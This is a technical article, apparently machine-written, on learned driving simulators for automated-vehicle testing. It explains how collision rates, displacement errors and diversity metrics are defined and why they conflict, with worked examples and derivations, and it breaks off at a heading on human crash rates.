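# Collisions, Displacement Error and Diversity in Learned Models of Human Driving

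## Driving simulators learned from recordings, and how they are measured

A traffic simulator for automated driving is a program in which engineers train and test driving software among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The software under test, the planner, controls one vehicle, usually called the ego vehicle. In a learned simulator, a model controls the other road users, which are called simulated agents, or sim agents. The model is usually a neural network trained on recordings of human traffic.

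Developers judge learned driving simulators by how often the simulated agents collide or leave the road, and by how far their paths lie from the recorded drivers' paths. They also measure how much the simulated futures differ from one another, since a driver at a junction usually has more than one plausible route. Changes that improve one of these measures often worsen another, partly because of how the measures are defined.

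The recordings, or logs, combine a map with tracks of position, heading and speed, sampled several times a second. Two public datasets recur in this field, INTERACTION and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. INTERACTION covers intersections, roundabouts and merging lanes in the United States, China and Germany. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classes it with the datasets filmed from drones. The Waymo dataset comes from sensors on vehicles that drove in six American cities and, according to the survey, contains more than 570 hours of data. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 486,995 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Each scene has one second of history and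 eight seconds of future, recorded at ten frames a second.

A car-mounted sensor cannot detect what is hidden behind a truck, so its log may show a driver braking but not the obstacle the driver braked for. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on such logs learns to stop for no visible reason and does so in simulation.

### Why replayed and rule-based traffic fall short

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recorded log, so that each vehicle moves exactly as a real one did. *SimNet* (2021), an early learned simulator, therefore treats replay as perfectly realistic but not reactive. Replayed vehicles cannot respond when the planner departs from what the recorded driver did. If the planner's car brakes a second earlier, the replayed car behind still moves as recorded and hits it, and the test records a collision that no attentive human would have caused.

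*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay in 2,636 scenes in which the automated vehicle departs from its log by turning elsewhere, shifting sideways or changing speed. When the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion, at least one vehicle collided with the automated vehicle in 83.46% of the scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose the departures to put pressure on the traffic, so this figure does not represent ordinary test drives. For ordinary scenes, *Apollo World* (2026) reports that 92.32% of runs passed the collision check under replay and 98.94% passed with reactive agents, which eliminated 86.54% of the replay collisions. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that replay inflates the total number of collisions but under-counts those the planner causes, presumably because a false collision often ends a run before the planner can cause one.

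Rule-based drivers react in limited ways. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a simulator that reads each vehicle's lane from the map and uses IDM to set the vehicle's speed along the centre line. An IDM vehicle never swerves, squeezes past a parked van or changes its planned turn. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan test platform, reports that IDM agents lead to fewer false collisions and longer usable runs. Pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan do not react, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

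*nuPlan-R* (2025) tested the recorded human drive in place of a planner, using a score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. The human drive scored 75.86 among vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 94.25 among learned ones. Diffusion-Planner, a neural planner, scored 83.21 and 88.46, so it beat the human drive in IDM traffic but not in learned traffic. Some of the human's gain is to be expected, since the learned agents imitate the sort of traffic in which the human was driving. But a simulator that takes about a quarter of the points off a normal human drive is a poor test of planners that aim to drive like humans.

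### One learned simulator, step by step

ITRA, short for "Imagining the Road Ahead", is a compact example of the learned kind. Ścibior, Lioutas and colleagues (2021), in *Imagining The Road Ahead*, designed it to predict the next three seconds of traffic from one second of history. Each agent has a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\psi$ and a speed $v$, plus a fixed length and width. At every time step the following happens for each agent:

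1. The simulator draws the scene from above, centred on the agent and turned to its heading. The colour image has 256 by 256 pixels, covers 100 by 100 metres and shows the drivable area and the other road users.
2. A neural network condenses the image and combines it with a memory of earlier steps, a list of 64 numbers.
3. The simulator draws two random numbers from a standard normal distribution. They form the latent variable $z$, which has no fixed meaning in advance; training gives it one.
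4. From image, memory and $z$ the network computes an action: an acceleration $\alpha$ and a steering angle $\beta$.
5. A formula for vehicle motion, the kinematic bicycle model, turns the action into the agent's next state.
6. The simulator gathers the new states of all agents and draws the next images.

The bicycle model treats the car as a rigid body whose rear axle lies a distance $l_r$ behind its centre. With a time step $\Delta$, it reads

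$$v_t = v_{t-1} + \alpha_t \Delta, \qquad \psi_t = \psi_{t-1} + \frac{v_t}{l_r}\sin(\beta_t)\,\Delta,$$

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t\cos(\psi_{t-1}+\beta_t)\,\Delta, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t\sin(\psi_{t-1}+\beta_t)\,\Delta.$$

A car travelling at 10 m/s with $l_r = 1.5$ m, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a steering angle of 0.05 radians moves 1.01 m and turns by about 1.9 degrees in a tenth of a second. The formula rules out motion that no car can perform. When Ścibior and colleagues let the network set position and heading freely instead, accuracy fell, and some simulated cars drove sideways or spun.

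Given the image and the memory, the action depends only on $z$. Depending on the draw of $z$, a car may leave a roundabout at the next exit or keep circling. Each distinct plausible behaviour is a mode, and a complete simulated continuation of the scene is a rollout. Repeated rollouts from the same starting point give a sample of possible futures. Within a step, the agents choose their actions independently and observe the others' actions only in the next image.

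Training adjusts the network so that the logged motion becomes probable. Since nobody recorded a value of $z$, a second network, used only in training, looks at the action that the driver actually took and proposes a distribution $q$ over the values of $z$ that could have produced it. The training objective, a standard one called the evidence lower bound, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(s^i_{t+1}\mid b^i_t, z^i_t, h^i_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z^i_t\mid a^i_t,b^i_t,h^i_t)\,\|\,p(z^i_t)\big]\Big),$$

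where $s$ is the logged state, $b$ the image, $h$ the memory and $a$ the logged action. The first term rewards accuracy. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises proposals that stray far from the normal distribution from which the simulator will draw $z$ later, when it has no log to consult. No term mentions collisions or road edges. The model avoids them only so far as the recorded drivers did and the network has picked up the pattern.

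### Open loop, closed loop and the growth of errors

A model runs in open loop when it predicts the whole future at once from the recorded history. It runs in closed loop when it acts, receives the resulting scene as its new input and acts again. ITRA does this at every step. Other simulators plan further ahead. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026), the model plans several steps, the simulator carries out the first part of the plan, and the model plans again from the resulting scene.

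Only a closed-loop agent can respond to a planner that departs from the log, but the agent's own errors also affect its later inputs. Suppose a small steering bias turns a car half a degree per second too much at 10 m/s. The sideways error grows with the square of time, reaching about 0.4 m after three seconds and 2.8 m after eight, which on most roads puts the car partly in the next lane. Human drivers seldom straddle lanes for no reason, so the model's input image is now unlike those in its training data, and its next action is likely to be worse. Rahmani and colleagues call the mismatch covariate shift and the result compounding errors. Wang and colleagues observed the effect in a current simulator, CAT-K, whose agents behaved abnormally increasingly often as a nine-second rollout went on.

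Ścibior and colleagues ran two experiments with ITRA that show how much the feedback contributes. In one, they replaced all images after the first second with blank ones, which in effect made the model open-loop. In the other, they kept the images but, during training, reset every agent to its logged state after each step, so the network never had to continue from a state its own actions had produced. Both versions predicted much less accurately and showed almost no variety. The second result is more instructive because the training error was close to zero. The network had learned to take one step from a correct position very well, but this did not make it accurate over thirty steps in a row. The blank-image result is weaker evidence against open-loop prediction in general because, as Ścibior and colleagues concede, their architecture was not well suited to it.

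A closed-loop evaluation does not necessarily test how simulated traffic reacts to a planner. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the Waymo simulation benchmark, one model controls both the automated vehicle and the rest of the traffic. The model can therefore coordinate all their movements to avoid collisions, which it could not do if a separate planner drove the automated vehicle.

### Counting collisions and road departures

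An infraction is a collision or a departure from the drivable area. Software usually detects a collision by checking whether the rectangles that stand for two vehicles overlap. Let $c^{k}_{i,t}$ equal 1 if agent $i$ overlaps another agent at step $t$ of rollout $k$, and 0 otherwise. For a scene with $N$ agents, $T$ steps and $K$ rollouts, a "collision rate" may mean any of

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{KNT}\sum_{k,i,t} c^{k}_{i,t}}_{\text{per time step}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k,i}\max_t c^{k}_{i,t}}_{\text{per agent}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_{i,t} c^{k}_{i,t}}_{\text{per scene}}.$$

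The off-road rate has the same three forms, which give very different figures. Wang and colleagues tested SMART, a widely used simulator that builds trajectories piece by piece as a language model builds sentences, and found collisions for 3.13% of its agents but in 15.10% of its scenes. GUMP, another simulator in the same test, reached 4.06% of agents and 36.30% of scenes. GUMP's collision rate is about 30% higher than SMART's per agent but more than twice as high per scene, because its collisions are spread over many more scenes. The recorded logs had overlaps for 0.56% of agents and in 5.20% of scenes, far above any real crash rate, so part of every such count must come from errors in the recorded positions and sizes.

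Papers use different units for collision and off-road rates, sometimes within one table. *RiskFlow* (2026) counts collisions per scene but road departures per agent and time step, so the two percentages are not comparable. *CounterScene* (2026) uses the same units but counts only collisions that involve the ego vehicle. *MDG* (2025) averages the share of colliding agents in each scene over all scenes, and its off-road rate excludes pedestrians and agents that were already off the road. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) ignores vehicle outlines and counts a collision when two vehicles' centres come closer than a set distance. The closed-loop tests in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) include an "at-fault" rate that covers only front and side collisions of the ego vehicle.

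The collision rate also depends on how repeated samples are combined. *RealDrive* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) drew six trajectories per scene from a planner trained on Waymo data and reported a collision rate of 0.0043 as the average over the six and 0.0016 as the minimum. The minimum is more lenient because five trajectories can collide without raising it, as long as the sixth does not.

### Distance from the log, and spread

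The remaining metrics compare positions. Write $d^{i,k}_t$ for the straight-line distance at step $t$ between agent $i$ in rollout $k$ and the same agent in the log. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are then

$$\mathrm{ADE}^{i,k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^{i,k}_t, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}^{i,k} = d^{i,k}_T.$$

That is the form in Rahmani and colleagues' survey and in most recent work. Ścibior and colleagues wrote ADE differently, as a root mean square:

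$$\mathrm{ADE}^{i,k}_{\text{ITRA}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(d^{i,k}_t\big)^2}.$$

The root mean square exceeds the plain average whenever the error varies along the path, and otherwise equals it. For an error that grows evenly from 0 to 20 m, the average is 10 m and the root mean square is about 11.5 m. ADE figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same dataset.

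With $K$ rollouts one can average the errors or keep only the best. The second option gives

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\mathrm{ADE}^{i,k}, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\mathrm{FDE}^{i,k}.$$

Another sample can lower these values but never raise them, so they mean little without $K$. The formulas above pick the best rollout separately for each agent, whereas *ECoSim* (2026) averages over the agents in each rollout and then picks the best rollout. For example, two cars each reach a fork whose two end points are 20 m apart. In reality, the first car went straight and the second turned. In one rollout both cars go straight, and in the other both turn. The minimum final error is zero when taken separately for each agent, but 10 m when taken for the whole scene, because each rollout gets one car right and the other wrong by 20 m. The scene-level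 version is stricter and takes into account whether the agents' choices fit together.

None of these errors says how varied the samples are. For that Ścibior and colleagues used the maximum final distance (MFD), the largest gap between the end points of any two samples for the same agent:

$$\mathrm{MFD}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k,l}\big\lVert p^{i,k}_T - p^{i,l}_T\big\rVert,$$

where $p_T$ is the final position. They used it mainly as an alarm for models that had collapsed onto a single prediction. The log plays no part in the formula, so a sample that ends in a field raises MFD as readily as a legitimate turn. A single outlier can also set the value, which a later measure, Cross-Pair Diversity, softens by averaging over all pairs of rollouts.

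### A fork in the road

An example shows how differently the metrics respond. A car approaches a junction where drivers go straight with probability 0.7 and turn right with probability 0.3, and the two end points are 20 m apart. Model A draws six samples, all of which go straight. Model B draws four that go straight and two that turn right. Every sample ends exactly on one of the two end points.

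For model A, the final error is 0 if the real driver goes straight and 20 m if the driver turns, so the expected error is $0.3 \times 20 = 6$ m, whether one averages over the samples or takes the best. Model B always has samples on both branches, so its best sample always has an error of 0. Its mean error is $\tfrac{2}{6}\times 20 = 6.7$ m when the driver goes straight and $\tfrac{4}{6}\times 20 = 13.3$ m when the driver turns, so its expected mean error is $0.7\times 6.7 + 0.3\times 13.3 = 8.7$ m.

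Now suppose that in one of B's two right turns, the car clips a parked car. The scene has ten agents, including the parked car, and the rollout has 80 steps. The cars overlap for five of those steps, and the simulator records the overlap but does not stop the moving car.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, one collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected mean final error | 6 m | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |
| Expected minimum final error | 6 m | 0 m | 0 m |
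| MFD | 0 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| Collisions per time step | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Collisions per agent | 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Collisions per scene | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |

A scores better on mean error, even though it missed the turn. B scores better on minimum error and MFD, neither of which reflects its crash. The infraction rates measure only the crash, and that one event gives a rate of 0.2% or 16.7%, depending on the unit. Deleting the colliding sample would leave B's minimum error at 0 and its MFD at 20 m, because a second right turn remains. Deleting both right turns would give B the same figures as A in every row.

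### ITRA's scores

ITRA had the lowest errors among the models that Ścibior and colleagues compared in 2021 on INTERACTION, with six samples per agent and a three-second horizon. The figures for TNT and ReCoG came from those models' own papers, and the figures for DESIRE and MultiPath came from the TNT paper.

| Model | minADE₆ (m) | minFDE₆ (m) |
|---|---|---|
| ITRA | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| ReCoG | 0.19 | 0.65 |
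| TNT | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| MultiPath | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| DESIRE | 0.32 | 0.88 |

ITRA's narrow lead over ReCoG in minADE compares the best of six ITRA predictions with ReCoG's single deterministic one, which favours ITRA. But if Ścibior and colleagues computed ADE as they wrote it, a plain average would make ITRA's figure slightly lower. The scores also depend heavily on location. A congested merging section in China supplies an outsized share of the data, and minADE there was 0.127 m, against 0.283 m at a German roundabout. MFD ranged from 2.2 m at the merge to 3.4 m at an American intersection.

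The much higher displacement errors reported in later work do not mean that the models are worse. Wang and colleagues report a minADE of 1.96 m for SMART on the Waymo data. This is more than ten times ITRA's, but it was measured over eight seconds instead of three and on different roads.

Ścibior and colleagues did not report collision or off-road rates for ITRA. They noticed that its simulated vehicles sometimes left the road in "non-sensical ways" on road layouts unlike those in the training data, and they expected training on more varied recordings to fix this.

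## What the mathematics says about the conflict between the metrics

At the fork, the model that never turned had the lower mean error, and the model that sometimes turned had the lower minimum error. Both results hold well beyond that example. For each metric, we can work out which model would score best if training succeeded completely, and check whether that model drives like people. Below, $p$ is the probability density of what real drivers do next in a given scene, and $q$ is the density from which the model draws its rollouts.

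### Mean error favours a single path

Let $Y$ be the logged outcome and $X$ a rollout drawn independently of it. The expected mean error is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert=\int q(x)\,g(x)\,dx,\qquad g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y}\lVert x-Y\rVert .$$

Here $g(x)$ is the expected error of a model that predicts $x$ every time. The expected error of a model that varies its predictions is a weighted average of these values, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. A model that always outputs the $x$ with the smallest $g$ therefore has the lowest mean error, but it has no diversity.

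The path with the lowest expected error depends on how one measures distance. With squared distance, it is the average of the possible outcomes. At the fork, where 70% of drivers go straight and 30% turn, the average lies 6 m from the straight-on end point towards the other, probably on the verge between the two roads. With plain distance, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest expected distance to the outcomes. If one option has at least half the probability, the median lies on that option, because moving a metre away adds a metre of error at least half the time and saves at most a metre otherwise. The best prediction at the fork under plain distance is therefore the straight-on route, with no allowance for the turn.

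Minimising the expected plain distance can still produce a prediction between the options when none has a majority. If three exits are equally likely and their end points form a triangle with 20 m sides, the best single prediction is the centre of the triangle, which is 11.5 m from each end point. Predicting one of the exits would give an expected error of 13.3 m.

For squared distance, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, split the error into three parts:

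$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_q-\mu_p\rVert^2+V_q+V_p ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean path and $V$ the total variance of the model or of the drivers. A simulator that reproduces human variability exactly has $V_q=V_p$ and scores $2V_p$. A simulator that drives the average path every time scores $V_p$, half as much. Averaging the rollouts first and then measuring the error of the average does not help, because $V_q$ then drops out of the formula and the score no longer depends on the model's spread.

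The remedy that Zhou and colleagues recommend when a model's probabilities cannot be computed directly is the energy score. It subtracts half the average distance between two independent rollouts $X$ and $X'$:

$$\mathrm{ES}(q,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert .$$

This score is strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution minimizes its expected value. At the fork, a model that always goes straight has an expected energy score of 6 m. One that turns a third of the time scores 4.22 m, and one that turns 30% of the time scores the minimum, 4.20 m. The conflict between mean error and diversity therefore comes from the formula for mean error, and a different formula based on the same distances removes it. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) reports both kinds of score for its predicted paths because a single path can have the lower point error but the worse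 energy score.

### Best-of-K error favours too much spread

The minimum error over $K$ rollouts has the opposite bias when $K$ is large. Suppose the model draws $K$ independent samples in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the error is the $r$-th power of the distance to the nearest sample. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Near a point $y$, a small ball of radius $\rho$ has volume $\omega_d\rho^d$, where $\omega_d$ is the volume of the unit ball, and contains about $Kq(y)\,\omega_d\rho^d$ samples. The distance to the nearest sample therefore shrinks in proportion to $(Kq(y))^{-1/d}$.
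2. Averaging over what drivers do, the expected error is proportional to $K^{-r/d}\int p(y)\,q(y)^{-r/d}\,dy$.
3. Minimising this integral while $q$ still integrates to 1 requires $p(y)\,q(y)^{-r/d-1}$ to be the same everywhere, which gives

$$q(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{\,d/(d+r)} .$$

In *Stabilization and limit theorems for geometric functionals of Gibbs point processes*, Schreiber and Yukich (2008) state the limiting error for samples from this density and credit the result to Zador. The exponent is always below 1, so it flattens the distribution, making common behaviour rarer and rare behaviour more common. A normal distribution stays normal, but its standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r/d}$.

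| What the error measures | $d$ | $r$ | Exponent | Widening of a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along a lane | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Distance between end points on the road surface | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1.22 |
| Squared distance between end points | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Distance in ten dimensions | 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 1.05 |

A modest widening of the distribution greatly increases the share of samples at its edges. Suppose drivers' sideways positions in a lane vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and a car has 0.9 m to spare on each side. Then 0.27% of real end points lie beyond the lane edge. With the exponent 2/3, which applies to minFDE, the share of samples beyond the edge is 1.4%, five times as high. The formula predicts too many samples where people rarely drive, but none where human density is exactly zero, so it does not by itself predict cars driving through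 buildings.

The best-known analysis for traffic, *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019), gives a different exponent. It concludes that a model trained on the error of the closest of $N$ samples, an objective called the variety loss, learns the square root of the true density, an exponent of 1/2. Thiede and Brahma's proof covers one dimension and plain distance, where the general formula also gives 1/2. They add that the result holds in any dimension as long as the distance to the nearest sample shrinks as $1/N$. On a plane, that distance shrinks more slowly, because halving the gaps between samples takes four times as many samples. The square root is therefore right for $d=r$ but not for end points on a road surface measured by plain distance.

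Thiede and Brahma's experiments only partly agree with the general formula. For a one-dimensional normal distribution and 256 samples, they found the lowest error at an exponent of 0.5, which agrees with both results. In ten dimensions the formula gives 0.91, but they again found values close to 0.5, even with few samples. They called this surprising, and it remains unexplained. They also trained a model on recordings from an American highway with $N=100$ and searched for the power that would best undo the widening. The best power was 2.00, the exact inverse of a square root, perhaps because positions on a highway vary mainly along the road and are nearly one-dimensional. For a pedestrian model, the same correction helped at the first two time steps but failed from the third onward.

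### Few samples reverse the bias

These results assume a large $K$. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2026), in *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions*, show that the limit is informative only when $K^{1/d}$ is large, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. With fewer samples, the best sampling distribution shrinks towards the centre.

One of their exact results shows how the best samples change with $K$. The true outcomes are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, and the error is squared distance. Among samplers that draw independently from a single sphere, the best uses a radius of $(K-1)/(K+1)$, and from $K=3$ on, no other independent sampler does better. With one sample the radius is 0, so the best sample is the centre, which also minimises the mean error. With six samples the radius is 0.71, and with a hundred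 it is 0.98. At $K=6$, every sample of the best-scoring model therefore falls where no true outcome does. The best-scoring distribution depends on $K$, which is why Zhou and colleagues reject the closest-run error as a way to calibrate random simulators.

Many forecasting models choose their $K$ paths jointly instead of drawing them independently. *MoFlow* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, predicts $K$ human paths together and applies the distance loss only to the closest. Zador's theorem gives the same limiting exponent for the best jointly chosen points, but the usual $K=6$ is far from that limit. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) argue that at this size minFDE rewards crowding several predictions into the main mode. The miss rate is the share of agents for which no prediction ends near the true end point, and it rewards coverage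 instead.

When an option is rare enough, the best placement of predictions can differ between minFDE and the miss rate. Suppose most drivers end up evenly spread over a 12 m stretch of road, while a rare option lies 20 m from the nearest prediction. Six evenly placed predictions on the main stretch give an average error of 0.5 m there, and five give 0.6 m. Moving the sixth prediction to the rare option therefore lowers minFDE only if more than about 0.5% of drivers choose that option. With a 2 m radius for the miss rate, three predictions already cover the main stretch, so moving a spare one to the rare option lowers the miss rate however rare that option is.

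Knoche and colleagues train one model by likelihood to predict the full distribution, and then choose the six predictions that suit each metric. With this method, a single trained model led the Waymo motion prediction benchmark on all its metrics. So conflicts between prediction metrics need not force a choice between models. A simulator has no such selection step, because its rollouts must be typical samples of traffic, not ones chosen to suit a metric.

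### Two directions of the KL divergence

Likelihood training avoids the biases of distance errors, but it has one of its own when the model cannot match the data exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only if they agree. It has two directions:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big]}_{\text{forward}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big]}_{\text{reverse}}$$

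The forward divergence averages over what drivers do. If drivers sometimes turn and the model almost never does, the ratio $p/q$ is very large at the turn and the divergence is high. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the logs, which ITRA's training objective does approximately. The reverse divergence averages over what the model does, so a sample on the verge, where $p$ is tiny, increases it sharply, while a turn that the model never samples hardly affects it.

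Suppose that 69% of drivers go straight, 30% turn right and 1% end up on the verge between, and that training can produce only a broad model or a narrow one.

| | Straight | Verge | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 | | |
| Broad model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

Forward KL selects the broad model, which covers both modes but leaves the road a third of the time, while reverse KL selects the narrow model, which stays on the road but omits the turn. A model flexible enough to reproduce the drivers' row would bring both divergences to zero, whereas under mean error even a perfect model scores worse than a single path.

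Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza combined the two directions in *R2P2* (2018), a path-forecasting model. Their loss has the form

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log\tilde p(x)] .$$

The first term is the likelihood of the logs and penalises missing modes. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises samples in unlikely places. Logs provide examples of driving but not the density $p$, so the second term needs an estimate $\tilde p$ learned from the data. It also lacks the part of the reverse KL that rewards spread, so on its own it would favour the single most likely path. The combined loss therefore shifts probability towards the main mode, even with a perfect estimate and a fully flexible model. With $\beta=0.5$, minimising the loss at the original 70–30 fork gives a turning share of 23% instead of 30%. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) counters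 the same tendency in a reverse-KL loss by adding weight to the spread of the rollouts.

### Keeping only the collision-free rollouts

One can also leave the prior model, the one learned from human driving, as it is and discard every rollout with a collision. Let $A$ be the event that a rollout has no collision, and let $f$ be any quantity computed from a rollout, such as average speed or whether a given car turned. The overall average of $f$ is a mixture of its averages over clean and colliding rollouts:

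$$\mathbb{E}[f]=P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]+(1-P(A))\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid \text{not }A].$$

Subtracting this from $\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]$ gives the exact change that the filter causes:

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f]=(1-P(A))\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid\text{not }A]\big).$$

If 2.5% of rollouts collide, filtering them out changes the share of any behavior by one fortieth of the difference between its shares in clean and colliding rollouts. For example, if the car turns right in 30% of clean rollouts and 60% of colliding ones, the filter lowers the overall share of right turns by 0.75 percentage points. The difference can't exceed 100 points, so the filter can't change any share by more than 2.5 points.

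A small absolute change can still be a large loss for a rare manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre occurs in 1% of rollouts and ends in a collision half the time because the model performs it badly, filtering removes half of its examples. Its share falls to 0.51%, while the average hardly changes.

Metrics computed from several rollouts are more sensitive. For minADE or MFD with $K$ independent rollouts, the same identity applies to the whole set, and the factor becomes $1-P(A)^K$, which is 14% at a 2.5% collision rate and $K=6$. This factor multiplies the difference in the metric between sets with no collisions and sets with at least one.

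The factor is also much larger for whole scenes than for single agents. If a scene has 50 agents and each has an independent 0.5% chance of colliding, the probability of no collisions is $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%, so the factor is 22% for the scene compared with 0.5% for a single agent. If those figures are for eight seconds, only about 15% of simulations would still be collision-free after a minute at the same hazard. For SMART and GUMP, the factor is the per-scene collision rate given earlier, which is also far from negligible.

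The factor of 22% matters for properties of the scene as a whole, such as whether anyone attempts a risky merge. It does not mean that each car changes its behaviour by 22%. If the agents were independent, requiring all of them to be clean would affect each one only through its own 0.5%. Real collisions involve at least two agents whose movements depend on each other, so this simple case does not give the true effect on a single car, which has to be measured.

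Filtering out collisions can bring the model closer to the drivers. Discarding the rollouts that collide and renormalizing makes every collision-free log $1/P(A)$ times as likely under the model, or 1.28 times if 78% of rollouts are collision-free. If the logs contain no collisions, the forward KL divergence therefore falls by $\log(1/P(A))$. This result fails for real logs that contain false overlaps, because filtering gives those logs probability zero.

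### Hard constraints and closeness penalties

The filter treats every collision-free rollout alike. *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo* (Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly softer version, which assigns a fixed penalty $c$ to each time step with an infraction and no penalty to other steps. A rollout with $n$ infraction steps has a weight of $e^{-cn}$ relative to the prior model. With $c=5$, a single-step collision becomes about 150 times less likely, and as $c$ grows, the result approaches exact filtering. For any $c$, two rollouts without infractions keep their relative odds from the prior model.

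A penalty on closeness changes those odds. Suppose that in a narrow street, 40% of drivers pass a parked van with a gap of 0.4 m, and 60% wait and pass with a gap of 2 m. Nobody touches the van, so a hard constraint against collisions leaves these shares unchanged. Suppose instead that a penalty rises linearly from 0 at a gap of 2 m to 3 at contact. The close pass gets a penalty of 2.4, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-2.4}\approx 0.09$, so its share falls from 40% to under 6%. The simulated drivers become too cautious, although the close pass was safe and normal. Increasing the penalty to remove the last collisions makes these passes even rarer.

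Exact filtering also lowers the share of close passes somewhat. If the prior model hits the van in one of ten attempts to squeeze past, the share among clean rollouts falls to 37.5%. This reduction comes from the model's failures and disappears as the model improves, whereas a closeness penalty reduces the share even for a perfect driver.

Closeness penalties are popular because they take effect before a collision. A hard constraint has no effect until contact, when it is too late to brake, so rejecting colliding actions one step at a time can produce strange driving. Suppose a simulated driver brakes early in 90% of rollouts and late in 10%, and a late braker can avoid a collision only by swerving violently, which the model would do one time in a hundred. Discarding whole rollouts that contain a collision keeps all the early brakers and leaves violent swerves in about 0.1% of rollouts. Step-by-step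 rejection keeps the late brakers too and forces all of them to swerve, so 10% of rollouts now contain a manoeuvre that the prior model almost never made.

Lioutas and colleagues address this with a critic, a neural network that estimates how likely the prior model is to avoid infractions after a given action. At each step, their algorithm draws many candidate actions from the prior model, randomly keeps some in proportion to the critic's estimates, and simulates only those. A later correction removes the critic's influence from the weights. The result approaches the distribution defined by the hard constraint as the number of parallel rollouts grows, even if the critic is poor. If there are too few rollouts, they may all already be heading for an obstacle at speed, and the algorithm wrongly treats the collision as inevitable.

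### When the model or the training is not ideal

These derivations assume that the prior model is good and that training finds the optimum. Filtering preserves the relative odds of collision-free rollouts, even if those odds are wrong. If the prior model never turns right, the filtered model never does either, and this omission can't be detected from its collision rate.

Training may also miss the optimum by a wide margin. When Thiede and Brahma trained a small network on the best of 128 samples from the start, it repeatedly got stuck in solutions that predicted the outer modes poorly, the opposite of the excess spread expected from the theory. Starting with a small $N$ and increasing it during training helped. Knoche and colleagues found that choosing predictions to suit the metric improved one existing forecaster, MTR, on every metric. When they evaluated distance errors for another, QCNet,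 this approach exposed a mismatch between the predicted distribution and the data. Zhou and colleagues fitted two stochastic car-following models to repeated drives by 11 people. The energy score gave the best predictions of any simulation-based objective they tried, but both models still varied too little and missed long-lasting traffic disturbances, because neither model could produce such disturbances.

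The likelihood argument also covers only predictions made from logged situations. Hwang and colleagues point out that errors compound in closed loop. A simulator's rollouts can therefore differ in distribution from human driving even when its predictions on the logs are good.

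## How often real drivers collide, and what recordings can show

Real drivers sometimes crash, so a simulator that reproduced human traffic exactly would have a collision rate above zero. The best estimates of the human collision rate come from studies that used it as a benchmark for robotaxis.

### Human crash rates per mile

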